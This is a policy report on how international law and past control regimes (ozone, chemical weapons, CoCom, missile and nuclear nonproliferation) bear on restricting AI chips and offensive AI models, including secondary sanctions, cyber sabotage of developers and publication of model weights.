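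Members disagree about who decides whether the exception applies. The United States has long maintained that each government decides for itself. When Nicaragua challenged the 1985 embargo under the WTO's predecessor, GATT (1986), the United States accepted a panel only on special terms that let it assess the damage to trade but not the validity of the security claim. In 2019, however, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels can check whether an emergency exists. It left the government wide discretion over how to respond, and Russia won. Under that approach, a country that restricts chips to a military rival has a plausible defence. It would find it harder to justify the same restriction against a friendly country whose companies merely compete with its own.

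A government can refuse to trade with a single foreign company by listing it. It has undisputed authority to forbid people on its territory, and its nationals elsewhere, to supply that company. Its authority is less clear when it also tries to control what foreigners abroad sell to the company.

### Reaching into third countries

Secondary sanctions penalise businesses in third countries for dealing with a target. Ruys and Ryngaert write in the first part of *Secondary Sanctions* (EJIL: Talk!) that a state may in principle deny foreigners access to its economy and financial system, because it has authority over its own territory. The United States could therefore make a data-centre company in a third country choose between dealing with a Chinese developer on its sanctions list and having access to the American market.

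Fining that company for a transaction abroad requires more. The United States has relied on several kinds of link, which Ruys and Ryngaert (2020), in *Secondary Sanctions*, examine in detail:

- An American parent company controls the foreign firm.
- The goods came from the United States, so its rules follow them when a foreign owner sells them on.
- The payment passed through American banks.
- The transaction threatens US security, which brings it under the "protective principle".
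- The foreign firm is helping others evade American sanctions.

Ruys and Ryngaert consider the connection rather weak in many cases and conclude that at least some secondary sanctions are of doubtful legality. The foreign direct product rule is open to the same objection because it extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

Such measures may also conflict with the rule against intervening in other states' affairs. *The Application of the Principle of Non-intervention to Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys, Ryngaert and Rodríguez Silvestre, 2024) starts from the premise that governments always adopt secondary sanctions to change how businesses in third countries behave. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly condemned unilateral sanctions, but these votes do not seem to establish a customary rule against them, according to research by the legal scholar Alexandra Hofer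 cited in Ruys and Ryngaert's 2020 article.

Companies often comply with foreign sanctions whatever lawyers conclude about their legality. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, European firms abandoned business there worth billions of dollars. Renault and Citroën gave up joint-venture investments, and Scania gave up a bus factory. That year the European Union revived its Blocking Statute, which forbids European firms to comply with certain American sanctions and lets them sue for their losses. Many firms evidently cared more about the American market than about the risk of a penalty at home.

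China's blocking rules are broader. Under State Council Decree 835, which took effect on 13 April 2026, officials can declare a foreign measure an improper use of extraterritorial jurisdiction. They consider whether it violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct, and whether it harms Chinese interests. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) explains that no person or organisation may then help carry out the measure. Those that do may face fines, frozen assets or a place on a "Malicious Entity List", and Chinese companies can sue them for damages.

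China objects to how far foreign jurisdiction extends but does not reject all extraterritorial law. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), the decree also authorises China to regulate conduct abroad that is sufficiently connected to China. Both governments therefore accept that a connection is necessary but disagree about what counts as one.

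In May 2026, China's commerce ministry ordered Chinese citizens and organisations not to recognise or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil. In August, China barred six American entities from transactions with anyone in China for assisting US sanctions over Xinjiang, as China Daily reported in *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

The dispute spread to AI chips in November, when the United States began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, citing the risk of diversion to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called this "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that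 China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted.

The rule is easiest to defend when it applies to chips leaving the United States, even if they are going to a third country. But if China formally declared the rule improper, a Malaysian data-centre operator that ignored the American conditions could lose its supply of chips, while one that enforced them could lose its business in China.

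### Ships and networks

A government can seize chips in its own port if the shipment breaks its law. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the country whose flag it flies. Warships may board foreign vessels on a few recognised grounds, such as piracy, slave trading or lack of nationality. Carrying chips is not among them, so the intercepting state would need the flag state's consent or Security Council authority. Disabling the ship remotely would raise the same problem. CCDCOE's *Scenario 16* (2023), part of an online guide to cyber law, also treats cyber operations against merchant ships as a matter of jurisdiction and freedom of navigation.

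Cyber disruption could also target a developer directly. Corn and Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that Chinese developers use to train their models. They think such an operation would probably not be a use of force. To count as prohibited intervention, it would have to coerce China on a matter that international law leaves China free to decide. They conclude that a carefully designed operation might avoid doing so, but they do not recommend one and acknowledge that there is little or no state practice on the question.

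Their argument works better for a limited disruption than for a campaign to stop a country from developing AI. Such a campaign would aim to take a choice away from that country's government, which is close to what they mean by coercion. Governments also disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a lesser intrusion can break, with France saying that it is and the United Kingdom saying that it is not. Whichever answer prevails will apply to every country, so China could use a legal argument for sabotaging Chinese laboratories to justify sabotaging American ones.

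### Force before an attack

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Corn and Jensen list three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises force, or a state acts in self-defence. A broken commitment is not an exception. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that even if Nicaragua had broken a binding promise about elections, the breach could not have justified force. It also held that force was not an appropriate way to monitor respect for human rights.

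Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, the attack must have begun. Many governments and lawyers also accept defence against an imminent attack, and often cite the test that US secretary of state Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the steamer Caroline in 1837. Under this test, the need to act must be immediate and overwhelming, with no other means available and no time to deliberate.

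In its 2002 security strategy, the United States argued for a looser standard of imminence to account for enemies who could use weapons of mass destruction without warning. This standard comes close to allowing preventive force, which is an attack on a danger that may develop later. Most states have not accepted preventive force as lawful, and in 1981 the Security Council condemned Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

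Lack of warning does not show that a state has decided to attack, although someone could apply the 2002 argument to cyberattacks because they may also come without warning. If possessing the capability were enough to justify an attack, American laboratories would have been lawful targets months before Chinese ones, because they had it first.

### Does developing or publishing a model break any rule?

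Developing AI almost certainly does not by itself entitle other states to act in self-defence, and it normally does not entitle them to take countermeasures. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack, and they think that in most cases it would not be prohibited intervention either. Their analysis concerns AI in general, but the result would be the same for a model that writes exploits unless a state also prepared to attack with it.

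Publishing model weights is a harder case because it gives the capability to people who may use it. The Nicaragua judgment, which is partly comparable, held that supplying weapons to rebels is not itself an armed attack, though it can be an unlawful use of force or intervention. A government that gave a model to a group it knew was attacking a neighbour's hospitals might break the law in the same way. Posting weights for anyone to download lacks that connection with a particular attack. If a private company posts them, its government is not usually responsible unless it directed or controlled the release.

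A government can still be at fault for what it tolerates. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments dispute how far this duty applies to cyber operations. The duty would more readily cover a state that shelters a known ransomware gang than one that lets a company release a programming model, because the harm from the model depends on what other people later do with it, often in other countries.

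## How have treaties and supplier groups dealt with countries outside them?

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention both require members to limit trade with states that have not joined. CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, and the Missile Technology Control Regime rested on informal agreement among supplier countries, and the United States did most of the enforcing against outsiders itself. Some outsiders cooperated in each case, but those that could make the goods themselves, or had strong reasons to want them, usually stayed out or demanded something in return for cooperating.

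### The Montreal Protocol

Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, and every country had ratified it by 2009, according to the WTO.

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries outside it. The current text, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes as *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons (fire-extinguishing chemicals) from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. The original 1987 wording, which UNEP also publishes, applied the export ban only to developing-country parties. The parties also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-parties, and to discourage exports of the technology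 for making CFCs. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the trade restrictions aimed to stop manufacturers from moving their factories to countries that had not signed.

A meeting of the parties could exempt a non-party from the trade ban if the country kept to the treaty's limits on CFCs and supplied data to prove it. The parties gave Colombia this exemption, according to the list of decisions published with UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*. A party that rejected a later amendment counted as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added, so each amendment that added chemicals renewed the pressure to comply.

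Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* points out that only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major CFC producers. Countries that needed to import CFCs therefore had an obvious reason to join. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that the trade ban gave much less reason to countries that could make their own. China and India, which forecasters at the time expected to account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008, could have ignored the ban and even formed a separate trading bloc with other outsiders. A ten-year grace period for developing countries had not persuaded them to join either. When negotiators met in London to amend the treaty, the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela.

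The London amendments of 1990 created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries paid developing ones to switch to other chemicals. China joined immediately, and India and Brazil followed in 1992. By early 1999 rich countries had contributed more than $847 million and the fund had approved nearly 3,000 projects. This sequence suggests that money brought in the producers, though the trade measures may also have helped. The wider export ban was due in January 1993, so India and Brazil also faced a deadline. Brack, who wrote a book on the treaty's trade provisions, concluded that they helped significantly to attract signatories.

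DeSombre shows that countries agreed to give up CFCs before cheap substitutes were available, so the substitutes don't explain the decision. The American manufacturer DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. That year an industry group said it expected no fully satisfactory alternative in the foreseeable future. Competitively priced substitutes for some uses appeared in 1988, but many others cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. Companies developed these substitutes because the treaty guaranteed customers. An American tax, which rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995 for the most common CFCs, then made CFCs more expensive than the substitutes.

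Substitutes still help explain the treaty's success, because they made compliance cheaper and gave the largest producers a product to sell under the treaty. American firms also wanted their foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. Trade penalties worked alongside these commercial interests, so the treaty's success doesn't show what penalties would achieve alone.

Paying countries to stop an activity can also reward them for expanding it first. In 1996 China asked the fund for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's governing committee refused and tightened the rules, but China's growing halon production had already improved its bargaining position.

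Smuggling also grew. In the mid-1990s, industry estimates were that up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use were illegal. Russia had not stopped production on time, and smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal. Many of the buyers were American garages, because adapting a car's air conditioner to another chemical cost between $200 and $800. DeSombre expected the trade to shrink as old cars wore out. In 2025 the parties were still negotiating measures against illegal trade, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting* (2025). Much of this was ordinary policing inside member countries, which was still needed even though every country had joined.

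### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, forbids its parties to make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, and treats countries outside the treaty more strictly where a chemical has fewer civilian uses. The examples and rules below come from *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by Rautenbach and Kumar, two staff members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty.

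| List | Examples | Civilian uses | Transfers to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Textile dyeing | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, triethanolamine | Plastics, cosmetics, cement | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

Countries outside the treaty had three years' notice of the Schedule 2 ban. During that time, members could still supply them if the recipient government provided an end-use certificate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Members still need this certificate to supply them with Schedule 3 chemicals. In it, the recipient government must state how much of the chemical it is buying, who will use it and for what, and promise that nobody will turn it into a weapon or send it to another country.

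These rules put only modest pressure on a state to join. Outsiders can still import Schedule 3 chemicals, which include those that industry buys in the largest quantities, and the complete bans cover substances with little legitimate trade. The certificate is unreliable if the government that vouches for the buyer is the one that wants the weapon. As a further check, U.S. Department of Commerce rules require exporters with a certificate to obtain any licence they would otherwise need.

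Many members were slow to put the bans into their own law. In a progress report for the members' 17th annual conference, the OPCW said that 108 states, 57 percent of the membership, had legislation fully covering Schedule 2 transfers involving non-parties. The others had accepted the obligation but may have been unable to prosecute a company that broke it.

The treaty nonetheless has 193 parties. When it had 190, the six states that had neither ratified nor acceded to it were Angola, Egypt, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea and South Sudan, according to the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy. The journal suggests that a state may prefer to leave its enemies guessing whether it has chemical weapons, because the uncertainty may deter an attack. Losing access to some dyes and flame retardants matters little to a government that thinks this way.

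Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with promoting universal membership. That is plausible for a country whose industry imports Schedule 2 chemicals, but a state with no chemical weapons and little chemical industry gives up almost nothing by joining, so it may join without the threat of a penalty. Near-universal membership is therefore weak evidence that the trade bans worked. The bans may still be worthwhile because they make it harder for the remaining states to buy ingredients for chemical weapons from members.

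### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 and lasted until 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty behind it. Members kept secret lists of nuclear, military and dual-use goods that they would not sell to communist countries, and a member that wanted an exception needed the consent of all the others. CoCom could not punish anyone, and each government policed its own exporters.

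Nobody expected the Soviet Union to join CoCom, but the group needed neutral countries to cooperate. Wrubel writes that the Soviet bloc obtained embargoed goods through Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, and that these countries also supplied some of the goods directly. Members also undercut one another. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American firm, asked to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and investigators learned that France had already exported such machines without consulting CoCom. France would not admit to the exports, CoCom refused the American request, and the company lost the sale.

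The United States tried to enforce the embargo beyond its own borders. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it could cut off aid to any country that let strategic goods reach the Soviet bloc. It also controlled *re-exports*, so a foreign buyer might need American permission to resell American goods or sell products containing American parts. No other member did this, and several allies thought it infringed their sovereignty.

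The most serious quarrel came in 1982. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Ronald Reagan stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that made the equipment under American licences. CoCom had not agreed to the ban. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and the United States penalised firms that delivered. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

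Europeans had much more trade to lose than Americans, so the United States was asking others to bear most of the cost of a policy they had not chosen. Wrubel cites figures from the early 1980s that put trade with the communist bloc at 1.7 percent of American exports, 2 to 6 percent of the total trade of the larger European countries, and 10 to 25 percent for some neutral ones.

An even better-known breach began in 1981. A spy ring led by the American naval officer John Walker had revealed to the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Soviet buyers then sought machines that could cut quieter propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold them four, and the trading arm of Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers to control them. According to King's College London, the price was $17.4 million and each machine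 weighed more than 220 tonnes. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, but Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that they were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad.

Japanese officials believe that the sale was discovered because a trading company's Moscow manager demanded money to keep quiet, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. American officials instead attributed the discovery to a series of clues. Export inspectors did not catch the shipments in either account.

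Japan and Norway punished the companies in 1987, six years after the contracts. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, its police arrested two employees, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five and promised to expand its inspection staff from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager. In 1988 the US Congress barred the two companies that had made the sale from selling to the United States for three years, and their parents from federal contracts for the same period.

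Japan and Norway were members of CoCom, so their investigations were domestic enforcement. The American penalties instead pressured foreign governments to improve their enforcement. The penalties could not undo the sale, and a speaker at a Heritage Foundation discussion observed that only Japanese law could have stopped Toshiba beforehand. But nearly three years later, a National Academies study found Japan committed to far more rigorous controls than ever before. The scandal also exposed failures in other countries, and few NATO members seemed to be enforcing their own laws adequately. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, reports that Kongsberg had worked with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets.

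One Pentagon official estimated that the machines saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25 to $30 billion to counteract. Japan disputed the damage, and the Pentagon had reasons to stress it. If the estimate was roughly right, it supports CoCom's critics, but it also supports its defenders, because it implies that the embargo had delayed this technology by years until two companies broke it.

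The United States used a reward to encourage neutral countries to adopt export controls. Section 5(k) of its Export Administration Act offered a country outside CoCom the same licensing treatment as a member if it agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's. Austria, Finland and Switzerland were among the countries that obtained such benefits. A neutral government that could not join a Western embargo could therefore protect its companies' access to American technology by running similar controls of its own. Like the Montreal Protocol's exemption, the offer depended on conduct and did not require membership. It also carried an implicit threat, since a neutral country that refused would continue to face slower licensing, so it is hard to say how much the reward achieved alone.

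It is hard to judge whether CoCom was worth its cost. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. Wrubel cites a news report that the Soviet Union still obtained about 30,000 pieces of advanced equipment illicitly from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s. Nobody knows how much more it would have bought on an open market. After the Cold War, the members dissolved CoCom and replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a broader and weaker grouping.

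### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), formed in 1987, follow voluntary guidelines that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and of their parts and technology. China was not a member, and in 1987 it secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 36 longer-range missiles for $3 billion or more.

The dispute that tested the MTCR concerned the M-11, a short-range Chinese missile that Pakistan wanted. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, describes the dispute in detail. China had not broken a treaty, because the MTCR is not a treaty, but American law still required sanctions on foreign companies that transferred the missile technology. The law made exceptions for countries that formally adhered to the regime, so joining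 could give a country some protection from sanctions.

In June 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies for sending M-11 technology to Pakistan. It refused export licences for high-speed computers, missile technology and satellites that China was to launch. That November, Secretary of State James Baker announced in Beijing that China intended to observe the guidelines if Washington lifted the sanctions. China confirmed this in an unpublished letter, and the sanctions ended in March 1992. By then American intelligence reports indicated that China had delivered guidance units to Pakistan. In December 1992 newspapers reported that analysts had spotted perhaps two dozen M-11s there.

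The Clinton administration imposed a second round of sanctions in August 1993, covering 11 Chinese organisations and Pakistan's defence ministry. China's main loss was again the launches of American satellites, which brought it income and prestige. The sanctions also threatened the satellites' makers, and Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied hard for an exemption. Within days of imposing them, the administration said it was ready to negotiate. China threatened to abandon its MTCR promise.

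In a settlement with the United States in October 1994, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of the regime's range and payload, which ended an argument over whether the M-11 counted. The United States then waived the sanctions it had imposed 14 months earlier. But the new promise covered only missiles, not the transfers of missile technology that both rounds of sanctions had punished.

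That omission mattered in 1995, when the press reported a CIA finding that China had recently delivered missile parts to Pakistan. American intelligence agencies agreed that China was helping Pakistan to build a missile factory, but differed over whether it would make whole missiles. Most of them reportedly believed that more than 30 complete M-11s were already in crates at a Pakistani air base. Satellites had photographed the crates but not the missiles, and both China and Pakistan denied the sale. Whether the sale had happened was as much a political question as a technical one, because proof would have obliged the United States to impose harsher sanctions.

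China made another pledge on missile exports in 2000, and the United States again agreed to waive sanctions (Arms Control Association, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). The Congressional Research Service (2002) still found it unclear whether China was following the stricter guidelines the regime adopted in 1993.

China's conduct did change over a longer period. Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that official American sources indicate the Chinese government is no longer directly involved in transferring complete missile systems. Chinese companies and individuals still sell missile-related goods, and the State Department named them in April 2026 as Iran's main source of a range of equipment for its missile programme. The United States sanctioned Chinese suppliers over missile programmes eight times between June 2023 and May 2025.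 Vann Van Diepen, a former American official, said that China had not devoted enough effort to stopping its companies and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". China has never joined the regime, although it has agreed to follow its guidelines.

How much of the improvement came from sanctions is uncertain, since some of it began before them. Syria is believed to have paid a deposit for another Chinese missile, the M-9, in 1988. In December 1989 China assured the White House that it was planning no such sale, and no public evidence shows that it delivered any. China also wanted American civil nuclear technology, which Congress had made conditional on its behaviour. Sanctions probably helped to produce China's written promises of 1992 and 1994, because China demanded sanctions relief in return. They did much less to prevent Pakistan from learning to build missiles, and once it had learned,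 a ban on selling complete ones mattered less.

### Why the results differed

The four cases differ too much to serve as a controlled experiment, but some of the differences help to explain the results.

| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | CoCom | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | High at first, but China and India could produce | Low for common industrial chemicals | High among members, with some neutral suppliers | High, but China was outside |
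| Ease of recognising the goods | Low, since new CFCs resemble recycled ones | Low where chemicals have civilian uses | Low for dual-use machines with false papers | High for complete missiles, low for parts and know-how |
| Cost of joining | Fell as substitutes appeared | Low unless a state wanted the weapons | Lost trade with the Soviet bloc | Lost sales and influence |
| Rewards for outsiders | Money, extra time and trade | Freer trade in chemicals | Easier access to American technology | Relief from sanctions and satellite business |
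| What outsiders did | All joined by 2009 | Nearly all joined | Some neutrals adopted similar controls | China made promises and partly kept them |

Refusing to supply outsiders puts the most pressure on those that cannot make the goods themselves. The ozone treaty's trade ban could persuade countries that imported CFCs to join, but it gave less reason to China and India, which could make their own. Similarly, China could already make missiles in 1991, so the United States had to threaten its satellite business to try to stop it from exporting them. Controls on offensive AI could put similar pressure on a country that lacks advanced chips. But if a Chinese developer already has a capable model, refusing to sell it another would give it little reason to withhold its own.

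An object's size was of limited help to inspectors. Machines weighing 220 tonnes passed through Japanese export control under the wrong model number, and satellite images showed crates but not their contents. Officials still needed to know what an object was and what the buyer would do with it.

Wherever an important outsider changed course, governments had combined penalties with rewards. The rewards also gave governments something to withdraw later. The ozone fund, for example, refused to pay for conversions at new factories. Penalties alone were hardest to sustain when they hurt the countries imposing them or those countries' companies, as Barrett's theory of treaties predicts. The pipeline sanctions lasted less than a year, and American satellite makers began lobbying against the 1993 sanctions almost at once.

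The ozone layer could recover despite some smuggling, but Pakistan needed only one willing supplier to learn how to build missiles. Offensive AI is closer to the missile case, and it leaves less time to bargain. The United States needed more than three years and two rounds of sanctions to get China to agree in writing that the M-11 was covered, whereas open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about six months.

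## Did sanctions, interdiction and force stop countries seeking nuclear weapons?

Governments have gone further to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than of any other technology. They have withheld reactor fuel, cut off aid, seized cargoes, sabotaged machinery and bombed laboratories. The threat of losing American support seems to have kept several countries from seeking a bomb. When a government was committed to getting one and could manage without American support, these measures usually delayed its program but rarely stopped it.

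The slow part of making a bomb is producing the explosive material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains an explosion. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, raise that share to 3 to 5 percent for most power stations and to about 90 percent for a weapon. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the fuel. Both routes usually take years and need specialised equipment, so most enforcement has concentrated on them.

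### The treaty and the states outside it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, and about 190 states have joined it. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promised to pursue disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire a bomb and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return, it may use nuclear technology for civilian purposes.

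India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined the NPT, so the first three did not break it by building nuclear weapons. India exploded its first device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal, which most historians date to the late 1960s. Pakistan tested in May 1998, about two weeks after a second round of Indian tests.

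North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It announced in 1993 that it would leave, suspended the notice, and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, dismantled them, and joined in 1991.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them during the 1970s. The NPT probably helped, but governments that wanted a bomb had good reason not to sign, so its membership partly reflects which states had already decided against one. Joining also did not guarantee restraint, since Iraq and Libya both ran secret nuclear weapons programmes as members.

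### The supplier rule and India's exemption

After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The NPT already required inspections of whatever its members exported, but a buyer could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and make bomb material in a domestic one. In 1992, after inspectors had discovered how much Iraq was hiding, the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a country without recognised nuclear weapons only if it opened all its nuclear material to inspection. This condition is known as *full-scope safeguards*.

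The rule hurt outsiders without anyone having to catch them doing something wrong. It affected India because India mined too little uranium for its needs, and by 2008 its power reactors were running well below capacity for lack of fuel. India still kept its weapons and refused to join the treaty.

In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the rule at the request of the United States. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and to maintain its moratorium on tests. Supporters pointed out that the deal opened more Indian reactors to inspectors than decades of refusing to trade had. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, and that other holdouts would learn to wait for a similar deal. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get one, but China kept selling reactors to Pakistan.

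The United States supported the change because it wanted closer ties with India as China grew stronger. Members of a control regime may stop enforcing it against an outsider because they need that outsider for something else, even if the outsider's conduct has barely changed.

### Threats that worked before any sanction

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) finds that since the late 1970s, the threat of sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear programmes, but sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way. Miller argues that sanctions have a poor reputation because people judge them by the programmes already under way and overlook the states that were deterred. He combined a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and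 Taiwan.

The date matters because in 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in certain technologies for making bomb material, and the United States began to impose penalties regularly. A government considering a bomb could now expect penalties. How much it stood to lose depended on its ties with the United States, including trade, aid and military protection. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple in the years since, or about one every two years at first and one every 15 years or more afterwards.

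Deterrence of this kind creates a selection effect. Suppose that 20 governments are considering a bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives up. A researcher who studies only the five sanctions campaigns finds a success rate of 20 percent, although 16 of the 20 governments have no bomb. As the threat becomes more credible, imposed sanctions look less effective, because the only governments left to punish are those that care least about being sanctioned.

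The claim is also hard to prove, because nobody can observe how many of the 15 countries in this invented example would have dropped the idea anyway. If ten would have, the threat deterred only five. Countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, so they have less need for a bomb. Many of these alliances were already decades old when the number of new programmes fell, which supports Miller's case. But exporters were tightening their own rules in the same years, so American sanctions policy may not explain the whole fall.

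The two case studies show how threats worked. In the mid-1970s South Korea arranged to buy a plutonium-separation plant from France. The United States warned that it might withhold finance for a power reactor and that the wider relationship was at risk, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan gave in to US pressure in the 1970s but later resumed some of its nuclear work. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, Washington made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

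Both governments had already begun their programmes, which seems to contradict the finding that sanctions don't halt existing ones. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, explains the difference. A credible threat can stop an existing programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being punished, because the threat gives it new information and it reconsiders. A government that expected sanctions from the start has already decided to bear them.

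The threat of sanctions also works only if the United States carries it out even when other priorities conflict. The United States cut aid to Pakistan over its enrichment work in 1979, but restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan to support the Afghan resistance. It cut aid again in 1990, by which time Pakistan could build a bomb. It sanctioned both India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests, but within about two months Congress exempted credit for food exports because American wheat growers feared losing sales to Pakistan.

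A government also needs to believe that it can avoid punishment by not seeking nuclear weapons. Miller's 2019 commentary for the think tank CNAS, *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, lists four cases in which the United States weakened that belief. Iraq dismantled its programmes after 1991 but remained under sanctions, and the United States invaded in 2003. Washington was slow to deliver the benefits it had promised North Korea in a 1994 deal, which it later abandoned. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew him. The United States withdrew from its nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was complying.

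Congress once made American threats more credible by writing them into law, but party politics can make American promises less credible. A reviewer in a roundtable on Miller's work, published by the scholarly forum ISSF, sees the end of the Iran deal as a sign of how tempting it is to drop a commitment made by a president of the other party.

### North Korea and the limits of sanctions

North Korea is the kind of country where Miller expects sanctions to fail, because it was an enemy of the United States, traded little with it, and had organised its economy around self-reliance. The 1994 deal, the Agreed Framework, worked better for a time. According to CNAS, it froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years, although the country secretly began to enrich uranium while the deal was in force.

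The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them as the tests continued. By the end of 2017, it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, and told countries to send North Korean workers home. China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, enforced much of this at first, and North Korean exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018.

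The pressure was enough that, at a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close facilities at his main nuclear complex if the United States lifted the most damaging sanctions. President Donald Trump thought the offer too small and refused it. By then, North Korea had tested six bombs and a missile that could probably reach the American mainland. Outside analysts estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

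Enforcement of the UN sanctions on North Korea depended on governments that had other interests. China did not want the neighboring state to collapse. Russia needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine and began getting it from North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had investigated violations for the Security Council since 2009. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

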